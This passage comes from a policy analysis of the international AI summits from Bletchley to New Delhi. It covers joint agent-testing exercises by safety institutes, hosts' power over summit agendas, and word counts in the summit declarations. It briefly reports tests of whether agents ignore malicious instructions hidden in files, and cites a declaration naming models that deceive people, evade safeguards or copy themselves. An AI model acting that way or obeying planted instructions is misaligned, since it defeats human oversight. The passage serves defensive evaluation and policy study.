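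Compatible rules can also be slow to produce. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, told the session that his firm had tried to build an AI model that would map different rules onto one another, and had found it much harder than expected. For example, an international standard may use "transparency" to mean that a developer can explain how the model works, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. A Japanese government adviser was more positive about the comparison with Southeast Asia, which had found far more common ground than gaps. Both can be right, because two frameworks may share principles that ministers can announce quickly and still take years to match line by line. Compliance specialists do that matching, and most of them would not otherwise be testing models for biological risks.

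There is therefore a fairly strong argument that work on compatibility competes with security work for ministers' time and headlines. The argument that it competes for technical experts is much weaker, at least as long as compatibility means compatible rules.

### What joint tests need

Work on compatible tests does take up the scarce experts' time, but it also partly serves security. If Britain's institute considers a model dangerous and Japan's considers it safe, someone has to find out, before either government acts, whether the model behaved differently or the institutes tested it differently.

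The institutes have run several joint exercises to learn how to avoid such disagreements. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), again from the Australian department, covers a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

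The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, systems that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States was not among them, although the cybersecurity tests used code from its centre.

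Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, an agent had to refuse a harmful request, ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or handle an unclear request without leaking anything. Human reviewers passed the larger model on about 46% of tasks and the smaller on about 23%. Two other models also marked the results. Depending on the language, one model's marks differed from the humans' on 15–36% of tasks and the other's on 23–41%, and both were usually too lenient.

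The institutes have to agree on methods before they can compare scores. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about what counted as unsafe, for instance when an agent sent a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In Farsi, agents that went along with a harmful request often completed only part of it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. An institute that recorded only completed harm would have counted these failures as caution. Canada's institute expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

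The other half dealt with hacking, under Britain's lead. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two sets of challenges, Cybench (40 tasks at a professional level) and Intercode (79 tasks, which proved much easier). They then changed one setting at a time:

- The choice of challenge set affected success more than anything else did.
- Changing the instructions, or removing a single tool, made no significant difference.
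- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), led to almost no extra successes.
- Raising the randomness of the output clearly hurt one model and barely affected the other.

On Intercode, the testers also found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Those tasks were still solvable, but anyone who overlooked the faults could underestimate a model's hacking ability. That would be a dangerous mistake for a government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

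All this is good evidence that security testing needs common methods, but weaker evidence that the exercise itself did much about catastrophic risk. Neither half of the exercise covered chemical or biological weapons, the results for fraud and leaks came from single runs, and Seah and colleagues say that methods mattered more to them than scores. Native speakers also checked the translation of about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, which is a lot of expert time to devote to fraud and leaked passwords if the same people could have been testing for something worse.

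A similar doubt applies to the network's first joint guidance, from July 2026. The network had by then renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. It has useful advice on getting a model's best performance, since testers may otherwise underestimate a dangerous ability. But it leaves out some of the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk, including tests of safeguards, of agents, of a model's tendency to misbehave, and of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, these may come later, and the next guidance will give particular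 attention to agents.

### Market rules and tests for severe risks

A piece of interoperability work is best judged by asking what decision it would change. In a paper that AISI summarises, France's institute gives evaluators much the same advice for when time, computing power and expertise are short. If the decision is whether a company may sell a product in another country, the work concerns market rules. If it is whether a government should treat a model as too dangerous to release without further safeguards, the work is part of frontier security.

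| | Compatible market rules | Compatible tests for severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Definitions, documents and legal duties | Tasks, settings, scoring and the level of danger that calls for action |
| Who needs it | Companies that operate in several countries | Governments that rely on one another's results |
| What success looks like | One set of documents satisfies several regulators | Two institutes test a model and reach the same conclusion |
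| How open it can be | Almost entirely public | Methods public, hazardous details restricted |
| Example | Comparing the Hiroshima and Southeast Asian frameworks | The hacking half of the 2025 exercise |

A public questionnaire suits market rules well, but institutes that want to compare tests for biological risks need a trusted channel, which a UN session attended by 170 countries cannot provide. Canada's institute, for example, argues for as much transparency as possible about how evaluators work, but would withhold sensitive details such as test questions on chemical, biological or cyber threats.

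Some work fits both columns. A shared incident-reporting system could serve consumer regulators and security officials equally well, and the 2026 guidance could help evaluators check a customer-service chatbot or test for cyber misuse. Time that safety specialists spend on work in the left-hand column may displace security work. Work in the right-hand column is itself security work, even if a summit programme lists it under "interoperability".

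The accounts of the Hiroshima process, the UN session and the joint tests list organisations and some of the people involved, but not how those people divided their time. Attendance lists would show whether the same officials went to the G7's digital working group and the testing network's meetings. CAISI's staffing before and after June 2025 would show whether it hired new people for its work on voluntary standards or moved them from security. The strongest evidence of competition would be a test for biological or cyber risks that an institute postponed because its specialists were busy with something else.

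## Who widened the agenda, and why

The host government mostly decided whether to put jobs, access or compatible rules on an AI summit's programme. The series has had no fixed mandate obliging a host to discuss frontier AI, and no permanent secretariat that could object if it did not. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Britain chose frontier AI as the subject in 2023, the year it announced £100 million for the task force that became its AI safety institute. Later hosts were equally free to choose subjects in which they had invested.

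### What a host can do with an agenda

Political scientists have studied similar powers in the chairs of negotiations. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, starts by asking why governments give a chair any power. Talks among many states can fail because the agenda is overcrowded or unstable, and delegations can use up scarce time arguing over what to discuss. Governments therefore let the chair decide how often to meet, the order of subjects, who may speak and how to sum up the result. The chair also gains private information, because states often tell the chair what they would accept but hide it from one another.

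A chair can use its position to help everyone reach agreement or to benefit itself. Tallberg assumes that chairs will try to do both, and notes that arranging an agenda is never neutral because some subjects go ahead of others. *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (Tallberg, 2003) distinguishes three ways a chair can shape an agenda. It can add a subject, give more or less weight to existing ones, or keep one off. France did all three in Paris. It added culture and the future of work, gave innovation and investment the most prominence, and left out the follow-up to the promises companies made at Seoul.

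Tallberg's theory fits the summits, with one odd result. Governments give chairs control over agendas partly to keep them manageable, yet the hosts in Paris and New Delhi used that control to lengthen them. A long agenda can suit a host because it brings more guests and announcements, but every other delegation has to prepare for the extra subjects.

The best figures on how far a rotating chair can shift attention come from the Council of the EU, where ministers and officials negotiate laws. (The European Council, where leaders meet, is a separate body.) A different country takes over the Council's presidency every six months. Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, collected the dates and lengths of officials' meetings from 1995 to 2014 and calculated what share of each month's meeting time went to each of 17 policy areas. He removed the long-term trends and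 split the remaining variation into differences between presidencies, seasonal patterns and everything else. The presidencies' share of the variation is

σ²(presidency) / [σ²(presidency) + σ²(month) + σ²(rest)]

σ² is the variance, which measures how widely figures spread around their average. If presidencies only followed inherited timetables and reacted to events, the result would be close to zero. It was 37% for research policy and just under 30% for telecommunications, development and fisheries. A typical presidency moved research about 31% above or below its usual share of meeting time. The result for environmental policy was zero. Häge suggests this is probably because a single working party handles all the domestic environmental files and by convention meets every week, which leaves a presidency almost nothing to reschedule.

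Häge says his method can refute the idea of a powerful chair but can do little to confirm it, because a crisis that happened to last six months would look like a presidency's priority. He also cites contrary evidence from Alexandrova and Timmermans, who found that holding the presidency made no difference to the agenda of the European Council, which resembles the AI summits more closely. But the European Council has core subjects that never leave its agenda. An AI summit has no such core, and its host has a year or more to prepare and, until New Delhi, also chose the guests. A summit host therefore probably has at least as much control as an EU presidency, though the four summits so far are too few to measure this in the same way.

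The AI summits also change hosts less often than the EU changes presidencies. An EU government that dislikes the current presidency's priorities has to put up with them for six months at most. After Paris, anyone who wanted frontier security back on the main programme had to wait a year for New Delhi, and the gap between New Delhi and Geneva is 16 months.

### France's five themes

France widened the agenda well before the summit. In July 2024, when President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, appeared on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), the presenter said the French called the event an "AI Action Summit". The French foreign ministry lists five themes: AI in public service, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India co-chaired the summit. A steering committee brought together about 30 countries and international institutions,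 and more than 800 people took part in contact groups that met regularly from summer 2024.

Safety had a formal place in this structure under "trust", a theme that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a seat on the steering committee, calls "trust and security". The Partnership also writes that the French government chose to move away from the safety focus of the first two summits. The commentary on eTrade for all, which welcomes the change, also calls it deliberate. "Agenda drift" is therefore a poor description of what happened in Paris, if drift means a change that nobody decided on. The French government decided months ahead to steer away from the series' first purpose, although the governments in the series never jointly agreed to abandon it.

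Part of the motive was economic. Just before the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, including several billion from a deal with the United Arab Emirates, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France* (2025). The transcript of a summit speech on Vie publique, a French government site, describes the investment as private French and foreign money for projects such as data centres. CSIS judged that the long guest list made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract investors.

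The EU used the occasion in the same way. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). Macron told the audience that Europe would simplify its rules because it had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world" (DFRLab, *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, 2025).

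French policy had begun to change before Macron appointed Bouverot. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed 18 months earlier that the act cover them. Kraus links the reversal to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder of the company and former digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with the act "could kill Mistral".

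A shortage of diplomats seems unlikely to explain any of this. The foreign ministry lists a "fully mobilized diplomatic apparatus" among the country's strengths in AI.

### India's seven groups

India's organisers widened the agenda further. Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, described three goals in an interview for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. He said the summit should help countries use AI to empower people and promote innovation, present India as the world's provider of AI services, and widen access to computing power, data and algorithms, especially for the Global South. The seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, covered subjects such as human capital and economic development.

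Safety got more attention in this plan than it had in Paris. Brazil and Japan co-chaired a group on safe and trusted AI, which was preparing a global governance framework and a shared collection of tools for evaluating models. Few details of the framework were available a week before the summit. Singh told Transformer that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion, but he thought the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and that over two years "the worst has not come true". When Transformer pressed him about a lack of focus, he said the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive", which he apparently considered a strength.

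Nicolas Miailhe co-founded AI Safety Connect, which organises talks on AI governance. He worried that such a broad agenda would dilute what Bletchley had started, and suggested that a good consultant would tell a host with seven themes to push one or two.

India also wanted as many signatures as possible. On the last day, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 governments had signed the declaration and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). A host that measures success in signatures has a good reason to leave out whatever a large government might refuse to sign, even if every delegation has plenty of staff.

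Indian industry benefited too. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported for Time that the event was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as it was a diplomatic meeting. Many AI companies announced deals with Indian firms that week. The Indian government presented voluntary "frontier AI commitments" that covered data on how people use AI and better performance in under-represented languages. The commitments did not explicitly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments against AI risks.

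### Switzerland's two priorities

Switzerland has chosen a shorter list of priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The second also covers responsible development, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government also wants to bring Switzerland's scientific, economic and diplomatic strengths into the discussions. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will oversee the preparations and help settle the themes.

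Frontier security would fit under responsible development, but neither priority names it. The minister in charge, Albert Rösti, spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 on behalf of about 40 countries. He listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He added that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries in 2027 and wanted AI governance to become operational. In October, Swiss President Guy Parmelin called India a key partner for Geneva and supported fair access to the benefits of AI, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

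The Geneva summit could still test how much a host controls the agenda. The Swiss have chosen two priorities instead of seven groups, which leaves room for a serious session on frontier models. Money may constrain them more than time, since Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes the budget as rather small, although Rösti expects the summit to succeed anyway.

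### Governments that wanted less

The main alternative to the scarcity explanation is that powerful governments did not want the work done. Kraus cites the change of US administration in January 2025 as a major cause of the shift. A few weeks later, in his first foreign speech, Vice President JD Vance complained in Paris of "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He called for international rules that help AI develop instead of strangling it, and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and General Data Protection Regulation by name. These were objections of principle, which a larger American delegation would presumably not have changed.

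The United States then declined to sign the summit statement. CSIS attributes the refusal to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN. Of these objections, only existential risk concerns frontier security. The broad agenda therefore gave Washington extra reasons to refuse, since a shorter statement about dangerous models alone would have left out diversity and the environment, and perhaps the UN. Washington might not have signed the shorter text either, because it reportedly objected even to a mention of existential risk.

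Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for declining. According to CSIS, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that Alex Norris, a British minister, denied that the government was siding with the United States. But the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had stayed away from the summit, and his national plan for AI put innovation first and scarcely mentioned safety. Britain seems to have lost interest in a broad safety agenda, but not in the parts that touch national security.

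Four months later, in June 2025, the G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus traces how far the leaders had moved from their earlier position. The Hiroshima code of 2023 recommends that developers test their models for biological threats. In 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 statement focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. It came with a detailed plan to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI.

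At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, put the US position most bluntly: "We totally reject global governance of AI." According to Arab News, he first said that the Trump administration had made the point many times. On the same day, the United States published a joint declaration with India that favours an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The United States still wanted to find customers at the summit. Kratsios offered American technology to countries worried about depending on others, promising that American companies would build AI infrastructure for them and that the customers would own it.

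This is strong evidence that the US government lost interest in international AI rules, but weaker evidence that it stopped caring about dangerous models, since it can test models at home while refusing to negotiate about them abroad. In its AI plan, the government addresses some risks but objects that too many international efforts have favoured burdensome regulation, as Kraus notes. Its centre at NIST still works on AI security.

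Kraus also suggests a reason for the hostility unrelated to workload. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy, because the phrase sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as dangerous capabilities. The Hiroshima code mentions the first three. If Kraus is right, a broad agenda can hurt frontier security. A delegation might reject a paragraph on biological weapons, or fail to consider it fairly, because of the paragraphs around it.

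Nor was Washington the only influence in Paris. Rob Reich, a political scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, names three others:

- French ambition in AI, and the wish to show that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies
- a successful campaign by supporters of open-source AI
- the breakthrough of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap model came close to the best American ones

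The order of events helps to separate these causes. France had renamed the summit by July 2024, before the US election in November and before DeepSeek's model shook the stock market in January 2025, so neither event can explain why France chose its five themes. They may well explain why nobody with influence tried to put catastrophic risk back on the agenda in the final weeks, and why leaders who might have raised it preferred not to annoy Washington.

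### Whether inclusion gained anything

People who argue that security was displaced usually say that innovation and inclusion took its place. Alanoca and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, dispute the claim about inclusion. They argue that no summit ever gave a central place to solidarity or the effects of AI on society, and that by New Delhi these subjects had lost even the space they had. Innovation gained space instead, along with the promotion of national AI champions, the companies that governments back as their country's best hope in the market.

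Alanoca and Okolo's evidence is mostly about who could attend the summit and where they spoke. The New Delhi summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, so some people could not come. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, raised the exclusion of civil society on a panel that also included the journalist Karen Hao. It was the summit's only all-women panel, and the organisers gave it the last slot of the last day in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo also cite an Indian digital rights group's map of the programme, which showed that the programme left little space for questions about power or accountability.

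Critics of the Paris summit used the same kind of evidence when they complained about back rooms and hotels. It is decent evidence of what a host thinks is important, but it can't show how much computing power or training developing countries gained from the summit. Some participants saw more value in the Indian framing. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that she liked an event that made it credible to talk about happiness and welfare, and that she doubted a summit in the West would have used such a slogan.

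If Alanoca and Okolo are right, critics who want to cut inclusion from the agenda would free up very little room for frontier security. Investment announcements and product launches took the prominent slots, and a host is least willing to give those up. The Swiss government seems aware of the problem, since it has ruled that sponsors may not influence the official agenda or the political results in Geneva, according to ICTjournal. The rule does not apply to the government's own wish to promote Swiss industry.

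### Lost capacity or lost interest

The two main explanations lead to different expectations about what governments would have done.

| Situation | If capacity was the limit | If interest was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that still care about frontier security | They cut this work too, because they lack people or time | They carry on, while others stop |
| A forum with more or better staff | Security work recovers | Staff makes little difference |
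| A summit only on frontier security | It produces results | It fails, or key governments stay away |

Willing governments mostly kept cooperating on AI. Kraus lists a memorandum between the British and Canadian institutes, a first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, and a statement of shared research priorities from Singapore, all while the summit agenda was at its widest. The joint test of AI agents in July 2025 also went ahead without the United States, the government most hostile to international rules. This evidence fits the view that governments lost interest better than the view that they lost the capacity to cooperate.

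But most of that work belongs to specialists who do little else, and they would be the last to feel a shortage of attention. Leaders and ministers would feel it sooner. In the same months, the British government kept delaying its AI legislation but found time for a plan on AI's opportunities. The prime minister may have had too many subjects to deal with, or may have come to care more about growth. Diplomats were also getting tired of the summits. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more of them, and would rather concentrate on commitments already made at the UN and elsewhere. They complained of a lack of tangible results, but a government with officials to spare would have had less reason to choose between the summits and those commitments.

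The evidence on staff counts more heavily against the scarcity explanation. In 2023 the G7 governments had enough expertise to write a code that covers biological threats. All seven are unlikely to have run short of it by 2025, especially since they wrote a detailed plan for small businesses. More people prepared the Paris summit than attended the Bletchley talks, yet security still lost its place.

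Other forums shifted in the same direction at about the same time. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies signed an accord on protecting elections. It expired at the end of that year. Nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it, and the discussion of AI moved to its opportunities. NATO added a section on the misuse of AI to its strategy in 2024, then in 2025 published a plan for rapid adoption that accepts some extra risk in procurement. Neither body takes its agenda from a summit host. The same overworked officials may cover several of these forums. But if a shortage of their time were the main problem, one would expect missed meetings and vague texts, and the new documents on adoption were quite specific.

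The New Delhi summit is the best evidence for the capacity explanation. The host was not hostile to safety, the summit had more working groups than Paris had themes, and safety returned to the agenda once Brazil and Japan were willing to run a group on it. This is roughly what should happen if extra working groups and people relieve a shortage of capacity, but also if two interested governments replace an uninterested one. Separating the two explanations would require a host that doubled its staff without changing its view of safety, and no summit has come close to that.

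The last expectation in the table is the hardest to check, because no government has hosted a narrow AI summit since Seoul. Bletchley and Seoul were narrow and had a supportive American administration, whereas Paris and New Delhi were broad and had a hostile one. The results of four summits can't show which difference mattered more. The joint declaration between the United States and India offers a little more evidence, since the two governments negotiated it without a hundred others and still wrote about entrepreneurship. But India had little reason to raise catastrophic risk, so the declaration is better evidence of what two governments with other priorities will agree on than of how narrow talks work in general.

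Interest may itself depend on how broad the meeting is. Lucia Velasco asked in Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country at the opposite end of AI development. She thought Washington might say things in a small group that it would never say in front of a hundred delegations. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment is more pessimistic. He told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forces a global conversation and the rest of the world has little leverage. A narrow summit would solve Velasco's problem but would not give other countries the leverage Leicht thinks they lack. Vance and Kratsios both objected to rules and governance, so a narrow summit that tried to set binding limits in 2025 would very likely have failed. A closed technical exchange on biological or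 cyber risks might have had a better chance.

For Paris and the G7, then, lost interest is a better explanation than scarcity, and France's loss of interest mattered first. Scarcity still contributed, because with unlimited time and stage space Macron could have courted investors without taking anything from frontier security. On a two-day programme some subject had to lose time, and the host's priorities explain why it was frontier security. A government that wants the subject back on the agenda would therefore do more by persuading the next host than by sending a larger delegation.

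## What the four declarations say

Hosts could pick an AI summit's subjects, but they needed other governments to sign the closing declaration. The declarations are the best record of what the signatories were willing to put in writing about dangerous models, and they allow a rough check on the displacement argument. If new subjects had crowded out frontier security, the declarations should have grown longer, with a smaller share of the text about frontier security.

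The four summits produced five texts, because leaders and ministers signed separate texts in Seoul. The UK Government published the Bletchley Declaration, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hosts both Seoul texts. The Paris Statement is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi Declaration.

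### Counting the words

The counts below cover the running text of each document, excluding titles, section headings, lists of signatories and the Seoul leaders' annex on safety science. Each row includes close relatives of the word, so "risk" covers "risk-based" and "inclusive" covers "inclusion" and "inclusivity", but "safeguard" and "include" do not count. Words within names also count, so "AI Safety Summit" adds one to safety and "UN Security Council" adds one to security. The main figure is uses per 1,000 words, with the raw count in brackets.

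| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (approx.) | 1,135 | 682 | 1,771 | 796 | 891 |
| Risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 12.4 (22) | 1.3 (1) | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 13.2 (15) | 17.6 (12) | 14.1 (25) | 7.5 (6) | 0 |
| Secure, security, cybersecurity | 1.8 (2) | 2.9 (2) | 6.2 (11) | 2.5 (2) | 3.4 (3) |
| Frontier | 7.0 (8) | 2.9 (2) | 7.3 (13) | 0 | 0 |
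| Catastrophic, severe | 0.9 (1) | 0 | 4.5 (8) | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation, innovative | 1.8 (2) | 7.3 (5) | 4.0 (7) | 3.8 (3) | 4.5 (4) |
| Inclusive, inclusion, inclusivity | 5.3 (6) | 7.3 (5) | 3.4 (6) | 5.0 (4) | 0 |

In a text of 800 words, one extra use of a word raises its rate by more than a point, so only the large differences mean much. The largest is in the Paris declaration, where "risk" nearly disappeared while "safe" and "safety" were still fairly common. "Frontier" disappeared completely in the same declaration.

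The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than the Bletchley Declaration and at most about half as long as the Seoul ministers' statement, even though the agenda had widened. Words about inclusion appear at about the same rate in the Paris text as in the Bletchley one and not at all in the New Delhi text, so they did not replace words about risk. The zero for New Delhi is a little misleading, because much of that text is about wider access to AI, which it describes in other words, such as "democratizing" and "empowerment".

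Singh and colleagues report different counts, listing 15 references to "AI safety" at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their numbers are close to the table's raw totals for "safe" and "safety" in the declarations alone, but the exact phrase "AI safety" occurs only four times in the Bletchley text.

*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on Sunil Abraham's website, gives a much higher count for Bletchley: 82 uses of "safe" and "safety". The page compares "major outcome documents", so its count probably includes other papers from the summit. Its figures for Seoul almost exactly match the combined totals for the leaders' and ministers' texts. The page also reports an 84% fall in references to safety between Seoul and Paris. But the two Seoul texts together are three times as long as the Paris one, so the fall per 1,000 words is only 50%.

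### A broad agenda from the start

The Bletchley Declaration is broader than the name "AI Safety Summit" suggests. Governments wrote more than 200 words about opportunities, public services and the UN's development goals before they used the word "risk". They welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity, and wrote that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

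The passage on frontier models, which contains the warning of catastrophic harm, is more specific. Governments named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control", meaning that a system does not do what its developers intended. They agreed on an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and basing national policies on it, including safety tests and more openness from developers. But the commitments were soft. Governments resolved to act on frontier risks only "as appropriate", and the word "appropriate" occurs nine times in the text.

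At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint goals. They listed the three together, as nouns or adjectives, in five of their nine paragraphs, and mentioned innovation and inclusion nowhere else. The leaders' text has the highest rate of "safe" and "safety" in the table, partly because it repeats this slogan. The leaders named no particular danger, and two of their four uses of "risk" are in "risk-based". The annex on safety science uses "safe" and "safety" 15 times and "risk" only once, because it is mostly about how safety institutes should work together.

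The ministers who met the next day wrote the most specific text of the five. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also addressed outside evaluations and the risk thresholds they promised to work on before Paris. They were vaguer about obligations, mostly writing that they "recognize" or "acknowledge" a role.

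More than a third of the ministers' text is about safety. The rest covers public services, small firms, energy use, workers' skills and help for developing countries. The ministers were precise about weapons despite this wide agenda, and even though far more governments signed their text than signed the leaders' vaguer one. France and India, the hosts of the next two summits, both signed the ministers' text.

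The ministers described the danger from chemical and biological weapons in one 41-word sentence. Either of the later hosts could have added that sentence to its text without cutting anything, and both governments had already accepted it. So, at least on paper, the breadth of the later texts does not by itself explain why the subject disappeared. Seoul's text was broad too, but Britain co-hosted that summit, and perhaps the later summits lacked a host that cared as much about frontier models.

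### The Paris Statement and its leaked draft

In the Paris Statement, "safe" and "safety" appear mainly in set phrases. "Safe" is used twice, each time in a list of virtues ending in "secure and trustworthy". "Safety" appears once among many questions for global reflection, alongside gender equality and consumer protection, and once in "Trust and Safety", which is also online platforms' term for content moderation. The other two uses refer to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, whose role the signatories praised.

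The statement uses the word "risk" only once, about information integrity, which means roughly whether people can trust what they read and watch. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control or safety tests, although ministers from many of the same countries had written about most of these nine months earlier. CSIS reported Britain's complaint that the statement did too little on national security. The text supports that complaint, since it does not contain the word "security".

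This wording was already in the draft of 30 January 2025, twelve days before the summit closed, so it was not a last-minute compromise. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces the whole draft. The draft left the number of participating countries blank and otherwise differs from the final version only in details such as a spelled-out abbreviation and a capital letter.

Transformer also asked specialists what they thought of the draft:

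- Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, found nothing in it but "platitudes". He noted the absence of anything concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems.
- Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, called it a wasted opportunity to build on the first two summits.
- Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, was kinder. He welcomed a planned observatory on AI's use of energy and thought a new platform for public-interest AI was promising, but he wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

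Bradley also thought that signing such a text would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if the US declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Transformer itself considered an American signature unlikely because of the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. The organisers therefore had a public warning several days before the summit, but they kept the text as it was. They may have cared more about those passages than about an American signature. They may also have been unable to reopen a text that dozens of governments had already approved. In that case a shortage of time did play a part, but the wording that stayed as a result had nothing to do with frontier security.

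The European Policy Centre listed existential risk among Washington's reasons for refusing to sign, but neither the draft nor the final version mentions it. Negotiators may have removed such a passage by 30 January, ten days after the new administration took office, or Washington may have objected to the praise for the two earlier summits.

### "Potential security aspects"

The New Delhi Declaration has a section on each of the summit's seven subjects. The one headed "Secure and Trusted AI" is the second longest at about 100 words, just behind the section on access to AI resources, but any description of what could go wrong has disappeared.

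One sentence in the 2026 declaration seems to be based on the Bletchley declaration. In 2023, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the reference to ways of addressing the risks.

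The New Delhi declaration also uses weaker verbs. At Bletchley, governments wrote "we resolve" four times. In New Delhi they mostly wrote "take note", a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without endorsing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text, once in the Paris text and never in the three earlier ones.

"Security" may have become the new word for the same concerns. Singh and colleagues describe how Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States reorganised its own institute that June. Both institutes still test models for cyber and biological threats, but pay less attention to bias and free speech. A British official might therefore read "potential security aspects" as meaning the same dangers that worried governments at Bletchley.

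Such a reader will find little support in the text. The signatories did not define the phrase, and "security in AI systems", a few words later, could equally mean protecting a company's chatbot from hackers. If governments had renamed their old concerns, "security" should have become more common as "safety" disappeared. But "security" was only slightly more frequent in the New Delhi text than in the Paris one, and about half as frequent as in the Seoul ministers' text.

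The New Delhi text also omits many other words, including "diversity", "sustainable" and "human rights". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a note from a Washington consultancy, points out that "inclusivity" is absent even though it was a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. The consultancy believes that outside pressure softened parts of the text, but does not say who applied it. The United States is the obvious candidate, since it refused to sign a text full of such words in Paris and signed this one, but no published document confirms that.

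If that is what happened, the safety language and the inclusion language were dropped for much the same reason, which is that India wanted the signature of a government that disliked both. This differs from displacement, in which one subject would have gained what the other lost.

Commentators from different camps also linked the declaration's mild wording to its long list of signatories. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the broad support was "by design". She notes that the declaration's playbooks and guiding principles create no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took the American signature as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and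 would not meaningfully protect the public.

### When "safety" left the draft

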